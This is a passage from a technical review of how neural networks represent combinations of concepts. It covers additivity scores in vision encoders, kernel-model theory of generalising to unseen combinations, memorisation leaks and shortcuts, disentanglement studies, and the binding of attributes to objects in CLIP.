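The theorem on stable readouts also requires the vectors of different concepts to be orthogonal. To measure this, Uselis and colleagues took the average absolute cosine similarity between centred concept vectors, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors along the same line. In pretrained models, it was 0.09–0.12 between vectors of different concepts and 0.53–0.55 between vectors of the same concept. In the random network, it was 0.32 between vectors of different concepts.

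The similarity within a concept is partly a product of the method. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the two vectors of a two-valued concept always point in opposite directions and have an absolute similarity of 1. For three equally spaced values, it is 0.5. This effect is much weaker on ImageNet-AO, whose images are each labelled with one of 80 adjectives and one of 80 nouns. For a large CLIP model on this dataset, the similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives, and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

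Low similarity between concepts is also easy to obtain, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03. Lee and colleagues raise the same issue for language models, where findings of near-orthogonal concepts became less convincing because random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. Pretrained concept vectors have a similarity of 0.09–0.12, which is higher than for random directions, so they overlap somewhat. The comparison with the random network is more informative because it shows that an untrained encoder doesn't produce such low values.

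Orthogonal concept vectors don't imply additivity either. In the local code, the averaged colour vectors are exactly orthogonal to the averaged shape vectors, even though the interaction terms are large. The angles are therefore informative only together with the additivity score.

Uselis and colleagues computed the angles in each model's original coordinates, without whitening. This choice affects the result, and it is easier to justify for CLIP than for DINO.

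### Does the score predict accuracy on unseen combinations?

Models with higher additivity scores tend to be more accurate on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues found this on all three datasets, with probes trained on 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though the trend flattens where most models are near perfect accuracy. The random network had the lowest additivity and accuracy. The same pattern appeared on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when CLIP's text encoder supplied the readouts.

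Accurate models were more additive than inaccurate ones, as the geometric account predicts. Finding no such difference would have counted against the account. The random network also shows that the architecture and the number of dimensions alone do not produce high scores.

The correlation is much weaker evidence that additivity causes the higher accuracy. Models with more or better training data may recognise each concept more reliably, which would improve accuracy on every combination and reduce noise in the additivity score. Many of the 28 encoders are different sizes or versions of the same few models, so they aren't 28 independent observations. Comparison with a single random network can't separate these explanations, because that network lacks both good features and additive ones.

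Part of the correlation may also come from the measurement. Uselis and colleagues use the same probes to calculate accuracy and to choose the directions for the additivity score. If a colour probe responds erratically to new shapes, it makes mistakes on unseen combinations and its scores are less additive. Using separate probes to measure additivity and accuracy would reduce this problem.

Comparisons within one model would be more convincing. If interaction causes the errors, a model should misclassify the combinations whose interaction terms push them towards the wrong side of a boundary, even when it recognises the same concept values in other combinations. Uselis and colleagues show a few such examples from ImageNet-AO. A SigLIP model often misclassified the images that fitted the additive pattern worst, but it got some of them right and some of the best-fitting images wrong. This is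 expected if only some interactions affect a readout, but a few examples can't establish that.

### Classifying images with recovered concept vectors

The additivity score uses concept vectors averaged over the whole grid. A harder test estimates the vectors from a few combinations and applies them to the rest. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, DINOv2 and two versions of ResNet-50. They solved for the concept vectors using two combinations per concept value, the number given in Proposition 4.1, and then classified each image by comparing its embedding with these vectors.

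No model achieved the perfect accuracy that follows from the proposition's assumptions, but on every dataset the best model exceeded 90% for at least one concept. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape, size and orientation. All four models exceeded 90% on the backgrounds in PUG-Animal. Additivity therefore seems to vary with the concept as well as the model, and an average score for a whole dataset doesn't show the differences between concepts.

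High accuracy in this test is good evidence of usable additive structure, because the vectors are tested on combinations that were not used to estimate them. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because, with only two combinations per value, estimation errors can accumulate along long chains of cells. Comparing an embedding with a set of vectors can also fail if the vectors have different lengths or if vectors for different concepts overlap. Repeating the test with one full row and one full column would shorten the chains and show how much of the error comes from estimation.

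### Adding two concept vectors in a language model

Researchers can also test a concept vector in a language model by adding it to the model's activations while it runs, for example to make its text more positive. A vector used this way is called a *steering vector*. According to Lee and colleagues, studies of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and similar concepts find that steering works best in the middle layers. Successful steering shows that the model uses a direction, while a probe shows only that the information is present.

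Steering with one vector says little about addition. Two vectors, such as one for a positive tone and one for a formal style, make a 2 × 2 grid of conditions. If $s$ is a score for positive tone, the interference between them is

$$s(\text{both}) - s(\text{tone only}) - s(\text{style only}) + s(\text{neither})$$

This is the fourth-corner rule applied to the model's output. If the style vector changes the tone by the same amount whether or not the tone vector is present, the two directions overlap and so aren't independent, but the interference is zero.

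The score should be in log-odds, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If each of two vectors alone raises the probability of a positive reply from 50% to 90%, adding their effects on the probability would give 130%, whereas adding their effects on the log-odds would give about 99%.

Adding two vectors to an activation is additive by construction, so any interference arises in the later layers or in how the output is scored. The interference may occur simply because two vectors push the activation further from its normal range than one does. Pairing the tone vector with a random vector of the same length as the style vector would control for this. Even then, the test would measure how the model responds to artificial activations, and wouldn't show that it represents naturally occurring positive, formal text as the sum of the same two vectors.

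The parallel steps that Jiang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2, and Yang and colleagues in Gemma 4, are more direct evidence of additive structure in natural activations. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 test by Guo and colleagues, in which embeddings were more additive for attributes such as gender, age and occupation than when those attributes were randomly reassigned. This rules out a complete absence of additive structure, but embeddings with only a small additive part could pass the test.

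### Curved features

Some concepts follow a curve instead of a line, such as weekdays and months, which form circles. Lee and colleagues list further examples, including spirals for numbers in several language models and for the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. These curves are consistent with additivity as long as changing another concept only shifts them, without altering their shape, size or orientation.

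In image models, some concepts need only a few dimensions but don't always follow a line. Uselis and colleagues found that, in a version of CLIP, the concept vectors for size and vertical position in dSprites lie almost along lines, while those for orientation form a smooth curve in two dimensions. In most cases, one or two dimensions account for 95% of the variance among the vectors of a concept with ordered values. Concepts with unordered values, such as the kind of animal, need more dimensions.

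Kutluozen and colleagues warn that $R^2_{\text{rev}}$, which expects a straight line, is low for a concept encoded faithfully along a curve. The score can also depend heavily on how the concept is described. On Shapes3D, whose colours form a circle of hues, the pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.56 lower than the random one when they described each hue by its position on a circle, but 0.08 higher when they numbered the hues in order.

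Whether a curve is additive can also depend on what counts as a concept. Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to 99 on a spiral that makes one turn every ten numbers. The units digit then determines the position around the turn, and the tens digit only moves the point along the spiral's axis. The digits are therefore exactly additive, even though the numbers follow a curve.

Now suppose the network places the same numbers around a single circle. Going from 0 to 5 moves the embedding in one direction, and going from 50 to 55 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. Averaged over all the tens, every units digit has a concept vector of zero, so the units digit affects the embedding only through its interaction with the tens digit. The circle represents the number well as one concept, but it isn't additive in the digits.

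Lengths can cause a similar problem. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position in a sequence by concentric layers. In a simple code of this type, the token determines a vector's direction and the token's position determines its length. If the length is 1 in the first position and 10 in the second, replacing one token with another moves the embedding ten times as far in the second position, so token and position interact. But if the network adds up the vectors for all positions, the code is additive when "first token" and "second token" are treated as separate concepts.

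Some interaction comes from the images themselves. A square looks identical after a 90° rotation, so any encoder must give both images the same embedding. An exactly additive encoder would then have the same concept vector for 0° and 90°, and couldn't distinguish an upright heart from one lying on its side. The dSprites images in the 2026 study include squares, ellipses and hearts at angles from 0° to just over 80°. Near the top of this range, a square looks almost unrotated, but an ellipse or a heart doesn't. An encoder that represents all three shapes accurately would therefore score below 1.

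## Tasks that cannot be solved by adding up concepts

Suppose a network must output "yes" for objects that are blue or circular, but not both. As with Olah's black circles and white triangles, the fourth-corner rule means that no linear readout from additive embeddings can do this for the whole grid, however accurately the embeddings represent colour and shape.

A large enough network with nonlinear layers before the readout can fit any set of answers for the training combinations, but this does not show whether those layers help with unseen combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, answer that question exactly for a simplified kind of network and then test how well the answer carries over to ordinary ones.

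### What a kernel model does with an unseen pair

A *kernel model* computes fixed features from its input and trains only a linear readout on them. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, the trained model's output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ is the dot product of two feature vectors, and training determines the weights $a_i$. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave roughly like kernel models, because their features barely change during training.

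Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation *compositionally structured* if the similarity between two combinations depends only on how many concept values they share. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape has this property. The features that an infinitely wide network with random weights computes from such a code also have it. The condition rules out similarities between particular values, such as pink being closer to red than to blue, so a model that uses such a representation can generalise only by recombining values.

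With two concepts, $K$ takes three values: $\kappa_2$ for identical combinations, $\kappa_1$ for combinations that share one value, and $\kappa_0$ for combinations that share none. We can write all three cases as one sum, in which each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$K = \kappa_0 + (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)[\text{same colour}] + (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)[\text{same shape}] + (\kappa_2 - 2\kappa_1 + \kappa_0)[\text{same both}]$$

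Substituting this into the formula for $f$ splits the output into four parts:

$$f(\text{blue}, \text{circle}) = \text{constant} + f_1(\text{blue}) + f_2(\text{circle}) + f_{12}(\text{blue}, \text{circle})$$

The term $f_1(\text{blue})$ comes from all the blue training examples, and $f_2(\text{circle})$ from all the circles. The pair term $f_{12}$ comes only from training examples that are blue circles. Pair terms let the model memorise any answers for the training pairs, but if there are no blue circles in training, their pair term is zero and the model can only add a constant, one number for blue and one for circle.

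The general theorem follows from the same argument. For any number of concepts, the output is a sum of terms, one for each concept value and one for each partial combination that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. If the training data contains small blue circles but no large ones, the output for a large blue circle still includes a term for "blue circle".

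### Addition, context and equivalence

*Symbolic addition* is one of three tasks that illustrate what the theorem allows. Two symbols each stand for a number, and the network must output their sum. A kernel model can in principle solve this by assigning each symbol a value and adding the values. If it assigns 3 to one symbol and 4 to the other, it outputs 7 even when that pair was not in the training data.

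In *context dependence*, a third input determines which of the other two the output depends on. Suppose the third input is an instruction, either "colour" or "shape". Under "colour", the output should be +1 for blue and −1 for red. Under "shape", it should be +1 for circles and −1 for squares. Training includes red squares, red circles and blue circles with both instructions, but no blue squares.

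One number per concept value isn't enough, because the instruction has to change the effect of blue. But training includes each instruction with blue objects and with squares, so the model can also use numbers for these pairs. It could give +1 to "colour" with blue and to "shape" with circle, −1 to "colour" with red and to "shape" with square, and 0 to every other pair. A blue square then gets +1 + 0 = +1 under "colour" and 0 − 1 = −1 under "shape", and both answers are correct.

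Lippl and Stachenfeld also describe a kind of context-dependent task that these models can't solve. Suppose "hue" means the same as "colour" and "form" means the same as "shape", but training uses the new words only with other colours and shapes, never with red, blue, squares or circles. A person could notice the synonyms, but the kernel model has no values that link the new words to these colours and shapes. Switching from "hue" to "form" therefore changes its output by the same amount for a blue square as for a red circle, while the correct output falls from +1 to −1 for the blue square and rises from −1 to +1 for the red circle.

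In *transitive equivalence*, items belong to hidden classes, and the network must output whether two items are in the same class. Let A, B and C form one class and D, E and F another. Training shows that A = B, B = C, D = E, E = F and B ≠ E. It follows that A = C, D = F, A ≠ F and D ≠ C. If training includes none of these four pairs, the model's outputs for them must satisfy

$$f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)$$

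because both sides contain the same four item values. If a positive output means "same class", the left side should be positive and the right side negative. The model must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong, whichever values it learns.

Ranking looks similar but is solvable. If A > B and B > C, the model can give A, B and C the ranks 3, 2 and 1 and subtract them to find that A > C. AND and OR are also solvable, but exclusive or ("one or the other but not both") isn't, because it has the same structure as transitive equivalence. Multiplication isn't additive, but the logarithm of a product is, so whether a task is solvable depends on the form of the required output as well as the rule. Keeping track of which colour belongs to which object also depends on pairs of values.

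### Memorisation leak

A model can fail on a task it could solve in principle, because training may not find the right values. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens, both of which depend on *salience*, a measure of how strongly the features represent single values and whole combinations. With two concepts, the salience of each concept is $S_1 = (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)/(\kappa_2 - \kappa_0)$, and the salience of the pair is $S_2 = 1 - 2S_1$. A code with separate units for colour and shape has $S_1 = 0.5$ and $S_2 = 0$, while a local code has $S_1 = 0$ and $S_2 = 1$.

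Most networks fall in between. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, put the pair salience of a random network with one hidden ReLU layer at about 0.15. Pair salience rises with depth, and Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in ReLU networks it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. A very deep random network therefore represents each combination of concepts almost as a separate item, even when the input is perfectly compositional.

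Suppose a model must add two numbers, each a whole number from −4 to 4 represented by a symbol, and trains only on the 17 pairs that contain a zero. Let the salience be $S_1 = 0.4$ for single symbols and $S_2 = 0.2$ for pairs. The only training pair with 3 in first place is (3, 0), so the value for 3 and the value for the pair (3, 0) must sum to 3. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit, which splits the total in proportion to salience, giving the symbol 2 and the pair 1. Likewise, 4 in second place gets a value of 2.67. The model is exactly right on (3, 0) and (0, 4), but it has learned no value for the pair (3, 4), so it outputs 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7.

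This is a *memorisation leak*, in which part of the rule ends up in values that apply only to training pairs. If $p$ of the numbers appear in training with every other number, and both these and the full set of numbers average zero, every output on an unseen pair is too small by the same factor:

$$m = \frac{p\,S_1}{1 + (p-2)S_1}$$

With $S_1 = 0.4$, the factor is 0.67 for $p = 1$, 0.80 for $p = 2$ and 0.89 for $p = 4$. The factor doesn't depend on whether the unseen numbers lie inside or outside the range of the $p$ numbers. The leak distorts the size of the outputs but preserves their order, so it matters less for a task that only requires judging which of two sums is larger.

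### Shortcut bias

A *shortcut* is a rule that works for much of the training data but isn't the intended one. For example, suppose a colour readout is trained without the blue circle. The rule "circles are red and squares are blue" is correct for two of the three training combinations, and the model can memorise the third.

Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate how much this affects the blue circle. If all training examples score +1 or −1 and combinations with nothing in common have zero similarity, the blue circle scores $2S_1^2/(1 - 2S_1^2)$ in the correct direction. This is 1 for a purely compositional code and 0.47 when $S_1 = 0.4$, so the colour is still correct in both cases. If the readout also has a constant with no penalty on its size, the score becomes $(4S_1 - 1)/(3 - 4S_1)$, and the readout labels the blue circle red whenever $S_1$ is below 0.25.

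In context dependence, the shortcut is to answer from the instruction alone. In the example with the missing blue square, two of the three training objects are red, so the answer under "colour" is usually −1. Two of the three are circles, so the answer under "shape" is usually +1. This shortcut gives the right answer in two thirds of the training cases, but the wrong answer for a blue square under both instructions.

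Whether the model follows the shortcut depends on the saliences. The table shows two cases for a blue square under "colour", where the correct output is +1. In both cases, the readout fits the six training answers exactly with the smallest possible weights, and the separate values for blue and square cancel out.

| Salience of each single value / each pair / the whole combination | From the instruction alone | From its pairs with blue and square | Output |
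|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.10 | −0.118 | +0.353 | +0.235 (correct) |
| 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.25 | −0.174 | +0.087 | −0.087 (wrong) |

Both rows have the same task and training data. In the second row, the model represents pairs weakly and whole combinations strongly, so it relies on the instruction and memorises the exceptions.

Lippl and Stachenfeld used a larger version in which each feature has six values, three for each answer. As with the blue square, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for nine pairs of feature values. The instruction predicts 67% of the training answers when training leaves out all nine pairs, 56% when it leaves out four, and 51% when it leaves out one. Each kernel model got either all or none of the unseen combinations right. With nine pairs left out, a model succeeded only if pairs had high salience relative to single values. With four or one left out, a much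 wider range of models succeeded.

Details such as network depth and the type of nonlinearity change these saliences. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this is why studies have disagreed about whether compositional representations help.

### Do trained vision networks behave the same way?

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image category stood for one concept value, and the assignment changed at random across ten repetitions. The images in a combination occupied separate input channels, either in the same position or some pixels apart. The training sets had 20,000 to 40,000 examples.

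| Prediction | Convolutional networks | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| outputs for unseen sums are too small by a constant factor | yes | yes, with more noise | yes, with more noise |
| the shrinkage is weaker when the images are further apart | yes | yes | yes, but only slightly |
| context dependence is above chance with one or four pairs missing and below chance with nine | yes | yes | yes |

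The second prediction rests on measurements in the convolutional networks, where moving the digits apart increased the salience of single digits. Larger training sets also reduced the shrinkage, as the formula predicts, with one unexplained exception. With four numbers fully covered, the networks did worse when the unseen numbers were outside the range of those four, although the range should have made no difference.

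A conjunction-wise sum also described the networks' average outputs well, with $R^2$ generally above 0.95 for convolutional networks on context dependence. This figure alone is weak evidence, because the correct answers are also such a sum, so any network that solved the task would fit. The below-chance accuracy on the hardest version is more informative, because a network that had learned the shortcut would score below chance, while one that had merely learned too little would score near chance.

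The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. The saliences in the convolutional networks changed substantially during training, so these networks weren't kernel models, and the formula for $m$ didn't fit them exactly.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 existing models trained to give each concept in dSprites its own coordinate. The models' representations were far from compositionally structured. Averaged over 50 random versions of each task, their outputs were still mostly conjunction-wise additive, and none of the models generalised systematically on transitive equivalence. But salience didn't predict how well the models did on addition, so the theory's account of the leak doesn't extend to them.

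### Rules with exceptions

A model sometimes needs both sums and memorised pairs. Cheng and Lippl study a ranking of nine items, from 1 (highest) to 9, except that item 6 beats item 4. Training covers the neighbouring pairs and the exception, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. The model should memorise the loop but still infer that item 3 beats item 7.

A purely additive model gets 3 against 7 right but can't represent the loop, and a purely conjunctive model memorises the loop but can't infer anything. A kernel model between these extremes can do both, but the exception may distort its ranks. Suppose neighbours outside the loop differ by 1. If the model ranks items 4, 5 and 6 at 0, then item 3 has rank 1 and item 7 has rank −1, so 3 correctly beats 7. But smaller ranks need smaller weights, and the smallest possible ranks are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for items 1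 to 4, and the same numbers in the same order for items 6 to 9. Item 3 then has rank −0.5 and item 7 has rank 0.5, so the model wrongly infers that 7 beats 3.

The trained model ends up between these two solutions. It comes closer to the wrong one when pairs are easy to memorise, as in a more conjunctive representation, or when the penalty on large weights is stronger. The penalty's effect is surprising because penalising large weights is a standard way to improve generalisation.

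Cheng and Lippl found the same weakness in language models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 with one to four billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. When the ranking had no exception, the models ranked unseen pairs successfully. When it had one, they still did better than chance within items 1–3 and within items 7–9, but their comparisons between these groups were inconsistent, and some models scored below 50%. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final readout of a Qwen model, strong enough regularisation made it systematically wrong about how items 3 and 7 compare.

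### Networks that learn new features

The theorem assumes fixed features, so it does not apply to networks that learn new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on transitive equivalence. With ordinary initial weights, the features barely changed and the networks failed on unseen pairs, as the theorem predicts. When the initial weights were a million times smaller, the networks learned new features and generalised correctly.

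Small initial weights favour solutions that use few hidden units. One unit can handle both A = B and B = C if it gives A, B and C the same weight, and it then also responds to the unseen pair A and C. The trained units had identical weights for equivalent items. Convolutional networks trained on pairs of digits also generalised when the digits were far enough apart, but not when they overlapped.

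Learned features also reduced the memorisation leak. Fully connected ReLU networks trained on sums that included −4 or 4 were perfectly accurate on the numbers in between. Learned features helped less against shortcuts, and feature-learning networks still failed on context dependence with nine pairs missing. New features help when they make the rule simpler to represent, but a shortcut may be even simpler to represent.

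*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also shows that fixed features are a serious restriction, since even deep convolutional networks can't efficiently learn hierarchical functions with them, although their architecture matches the task. In a larger example of successful learning, Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on modular tasks whose correct outputs weren't sums of the outputs for each module. There is less theory for such tasks. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) predicts when networks acquire a given rule, but only for additive rules in linear networks.

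### Why separating the concepts wasn't enough

Researchers studying disentanglement ran into these problems earlier. They hoped that a network with a separate coordinate for each concept would recombine concepts easily. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this with variational autoencoders in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*.

An easy test on dSprites left one of 243 groups of combinations out of the training data. The group contained ellipses of certain sizes and angles in one corner, and all the models could reconstruct the missing images. A harder test left out every image with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. All the models failed, however well they separated the concepts. The less disentangled ones tended to draw a blob in the right place, and the more disentangled ones tended to draw a similar shape that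 had appeared there in training. A decoder that received the true concept values instead of an encoder's output also failed.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found that encoders make the same kind of error. Their models separated the concepts almost perfectly on training images, but mapped squares on the right to the coordinates of familiar combinations. Encoders trained only to output the true concept values had the same problem.

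The models succeeded when the missing combinations paired a floor colour with a wall colour. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two concepts interact by affecting the same pixels. Floor and wall colour affect separate parts of the image, but shape and position jointly determine each pixel. Two models with more specialised designs, one designed for discrete concepts such as shape, also failed when the concepts interacted. The successful and unsuccessful tests removed different shares of the data, so interaction may not be the only cause of the failures.

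The kernel theory suggests why interaction matters so much. If a decoder had fixed features, each pixel of an unseen combination would be a sum of a value for "square" and a value for "right". Such a sum can produce the correct colours for a floor and a wall, but it can't produce a square on the right, because the square's pixels depend on the combination of shape and position.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of sum in a trained network. They trained a decoder to draw a single bright spot from its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The training data included every value of each coordinate, but no spots in the central region. Given coordinates in that region, the decoder drew several spots elsewhere. The picture was approximately the sum of one response to the horizontal coordinate and another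 to the vertical coordinate, each resembling a blend of training images.

The network generalised well when Liang and colleagues used its architecture or extra training data to force it to turn each coordinate into a pattern in the image. This is likely because a round, blurred spot is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe. Once the network can draw both stripes, it can produce a spot wherever they cross by applying the same simple operation at every pixel, which it can't do with the coordinates alone.

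*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) compared 17 methods, with and without labels, on four datasets. According to Montero and colleagues, the methods had moderate success on some artificial images but did much worse on more realistic ones. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) found that classifiers trained on disentangled representations often did no better than chance on new combinations of shape and size.

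Some of the tests may have been too easy. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that removing one corner of the grid from the training data can leave test images that differ from a training image in only one relevant concept. That paper and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) both describe the relationship between disentanglement and recombination as unsettled.

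These results are evidence against the claim that separate concepts are sufficient, but they don't show that networks can't learn interactions. Most of the models were small and trained from scratch on narrow data. Farid and colleagues' diffusion model drew small blue triangles correctly after training on four combinations, even though size and shape jointly determine the pixels.

### Transferring an interaction from a similar case

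Several theories that guarantee recombination restrict how concepts can interact. Some require each concept to affect a separate set of pixels, others require the image to be a sum of parts, and a later extension allows polynomial interactions. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows almost any interaction, provided that it occurs somewhere in the training data.

Kong and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of peacocks, of rice and of a chicken eating rice, but never of a peacock eating rice. They describe images with a hierarchy in which "peacock" and "chicken" both lead to lower-level concepts such as "beak". The beak interacts with rice in the same way for both birds, so the model can learn that interaction from chickens and the colourful tail from other pictures of peacocks.

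In their theorem, each hidden variable in the hierarchy depends on a few variables above it, its *parents*. A new combination is composable if, for every hidden variable, some training combination covers all the values that that variable's parents can take in the new combination. Different variables can rely on different training combinations. The condition is easier to meet when each variable has few parents, so sparse hierarchies support more recombination.

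Context dependence is similarly solvable because training includes every pair of values the rule needs. The hierarchy also lets different inputs share a hidden variable. In transitive equivalence, if A, B and C all lead to the same hidden class, the training pair A = B already covers the pair of classes needed for A and C. This matches the solution the feature-learning networks found.

A network still has to discover the hierarchy. Kong and colleagues prove that text–image pairs can determine it, but only under conditions that include a smooth, invertible relationship between the hidden variables and the image. They also applied the idea to a diffusion model, treating its denoising steps as levels of the hierarchy and encouraging sparse attention to each concept. The model then did better on benchmarks for combining concepts, but this doesn't show that it had learned the hierarchy in the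 theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover an interaction specific to the new pair, such as a peacock that eats rice in a way no other bird does.

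## Which attribute belongs to which object

Most of the experiments so far used pictures of a single object. With two objects, a network must also represent which concept values belong to the same object. This problem is known as *binding*, and simply adding concept vectors can't solve it.

### Two scenes with the same sum

In the earlier worked example, an additive network put the red square at (1, 1), the red circle at (1, −1), the blue square at (−1, 1) and the blue circle at (−1, −1). Suppose it embeds a scene by adding up the embeddings of its objects:

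- red square and blue circle: (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0)
- blue square and red circle: (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Both scenes get the same vector, so no readout can tell them apart, however powerful it is.

If the objects' embeddings have interaction terms, the two scenes differ by

$$e_{11} + e_{22} - e_{12} - e_{21}$$

where colour 1 is red, colour 2 is blue, shape 1 is the square and shape 2 is the circle. This is also the amount by which the fourth-corner rule misses the blue circle. When scenes are sums of objects, the interaction term is therefore the only thing that can carry the pairing. A conjunctive code has large interaction terms and so solves binding, but at the cost of recombination.

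Encoding each object's position partly solves the problem of matching attributes to objects. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes a scheme that represents an ordered pair $(x, y)$ as $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are different fixed matrices. If $A$ marks the left object and $B$ the right one, a red square to the left of a blue circle no longer gets the same vector as a blue square to the left of a red circle.

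A linear readout still can't recover the colour of the square if the square may be on either side. Two layouts have a red square and a blue circle, and two have a blue square and a red circle. Within each pair, every colour and every shape appears once on the left and once on the right. Any linear score therefore has the same total over each pair, so it can't be positive for both layouts in the first pair and negative for both in the second.

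### CLIP and swapped captions

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP an image of two objects and two captions with the colours swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP chose the correct caption about as often as it would by guessing.

They then trained linear probes separately on the image embeddings and the caption embeddings. Each kind of object had its own probe. For example, the cube probe was trained to predict the cube's colour. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in the probes' training data.

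| Dataset | Choosing the right caption | Probe on images | Probe on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured solids) | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 95% | 100% |

In PUG:SPAR, the left animal is always blue or grass-textured and the right one is always red or stone-textured, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove the link between position and attribute.

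The paper compares the probes with random guessing among all the colours, which is right 12.5% of the time on CLEVR. A stricter baseline is a probe on an embedding that records both colours but not which object has which. Guessing between the two colours would be right about 56% of the time on CLEVR, where the objects sometimes have the same colour, and 50% of the time on the animals. The probes on CLIP are far more accurate than either baseline.

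As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from random weights to report only which colours a CLEVR scene contained. Probes for the pairing of colours with objects reached 66% on the image encoder and 85% on the text encoder. Both figures are above 56%, so these encoders retained some pairing information that their training did not require. Koishigarina and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such encoders lack the structure that binding needs.

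As the number of objects rose from two to ten, the caption probes' accuracy stayed above 80%, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%.

In another test, a probe had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while accuracy with a randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance. This is weaker evidence for binding than it appears, because a plain sum of concept vectors could in principle also support this detection. The sum contains the number of red objects and the number of cubes, which are equal unless the red sphere is present and adds one red object.

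### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both encoders contain the pairing, CLIP's failure must come from how it compares them. Because CLIP's score is a dot product, pairing information affects it only if the two encoders store that information in matching directions. Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix $A$ between them:

$$\text{score} = f_{\text{image}} \cdot A f_{\text{text}}$$

They froze CLIP and trained only $A$, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. This meant training 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million if the encoders were retrained. On held-out pairs of objects, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78, as expected if $A$ aligned the two sets of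 directions.

The gains were smaller on photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on a test of relations between objects, from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes, and from 62% to 74% on a test with fluent swapped captions. Some of these gains may come from recognising implausible captions, because the training included captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives. When Koishigarina and colleagues left these out, the relation score was 59%, below the original CLIP's 63%. The repair also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, where CLIP has to name a single object, from 56% to 46%.

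The repair works for new pairs of familiar objects but not for new objects. On a different split of CLEVR, where training left out some colour–shape combinations such as brown cubes, it scored only 1.29%. Retraining the whole of CLIP did no better, at 0.25%.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Why can a linear probe recover the pairing at all? Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, find that the embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects. To estimate the vector for a red cube, they averaged the embeddings of all scenes that contain one. They then measured how much of the variance in scene embeddings these object vectors explain, and compared this with a sum of vectors for single concept values:

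| Encoder | $R^2$ from objects | $R^2$ from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| random weights, captions | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| random weights, images | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The image results are for PUG:SPARE, and all the vectors depend on the object's position. With one vector per object regardless of position, the object score for CLIP's images falls to 0.75 and the concept score to 0.30. Results were similar for scenes with three objects, with an $R^2$ of 0.72 from objects and 0.67 from concept values on CLEVR.

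In the table, whole objects explain 8 to 13 percentage points more of CLIP's variance than separate concept values do. This additional variance encodes which concept values belong to the same object. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the image embeddings, the accuracy of probes for single concept values fell from 94% to 5%, but that of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less.

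Before any subtraction, probes recognised the objects in 60% of captions and 71% of images when the encoder had random weights, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP. Much of the pairing that probes can decode therefore doesn't depend on pretraining.

Uselis and colleagues ran a stricter test by editing embeddings. To turn a red cube into a green one, they subtracted the red cube's vector from the scene's embedding and added the green cube's. On CLEVR, the nearest real embedding was then that of the intended scene in essentially every case. This still held 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, so a red cube contributes much the same vector whether it appears alone or with other objects.

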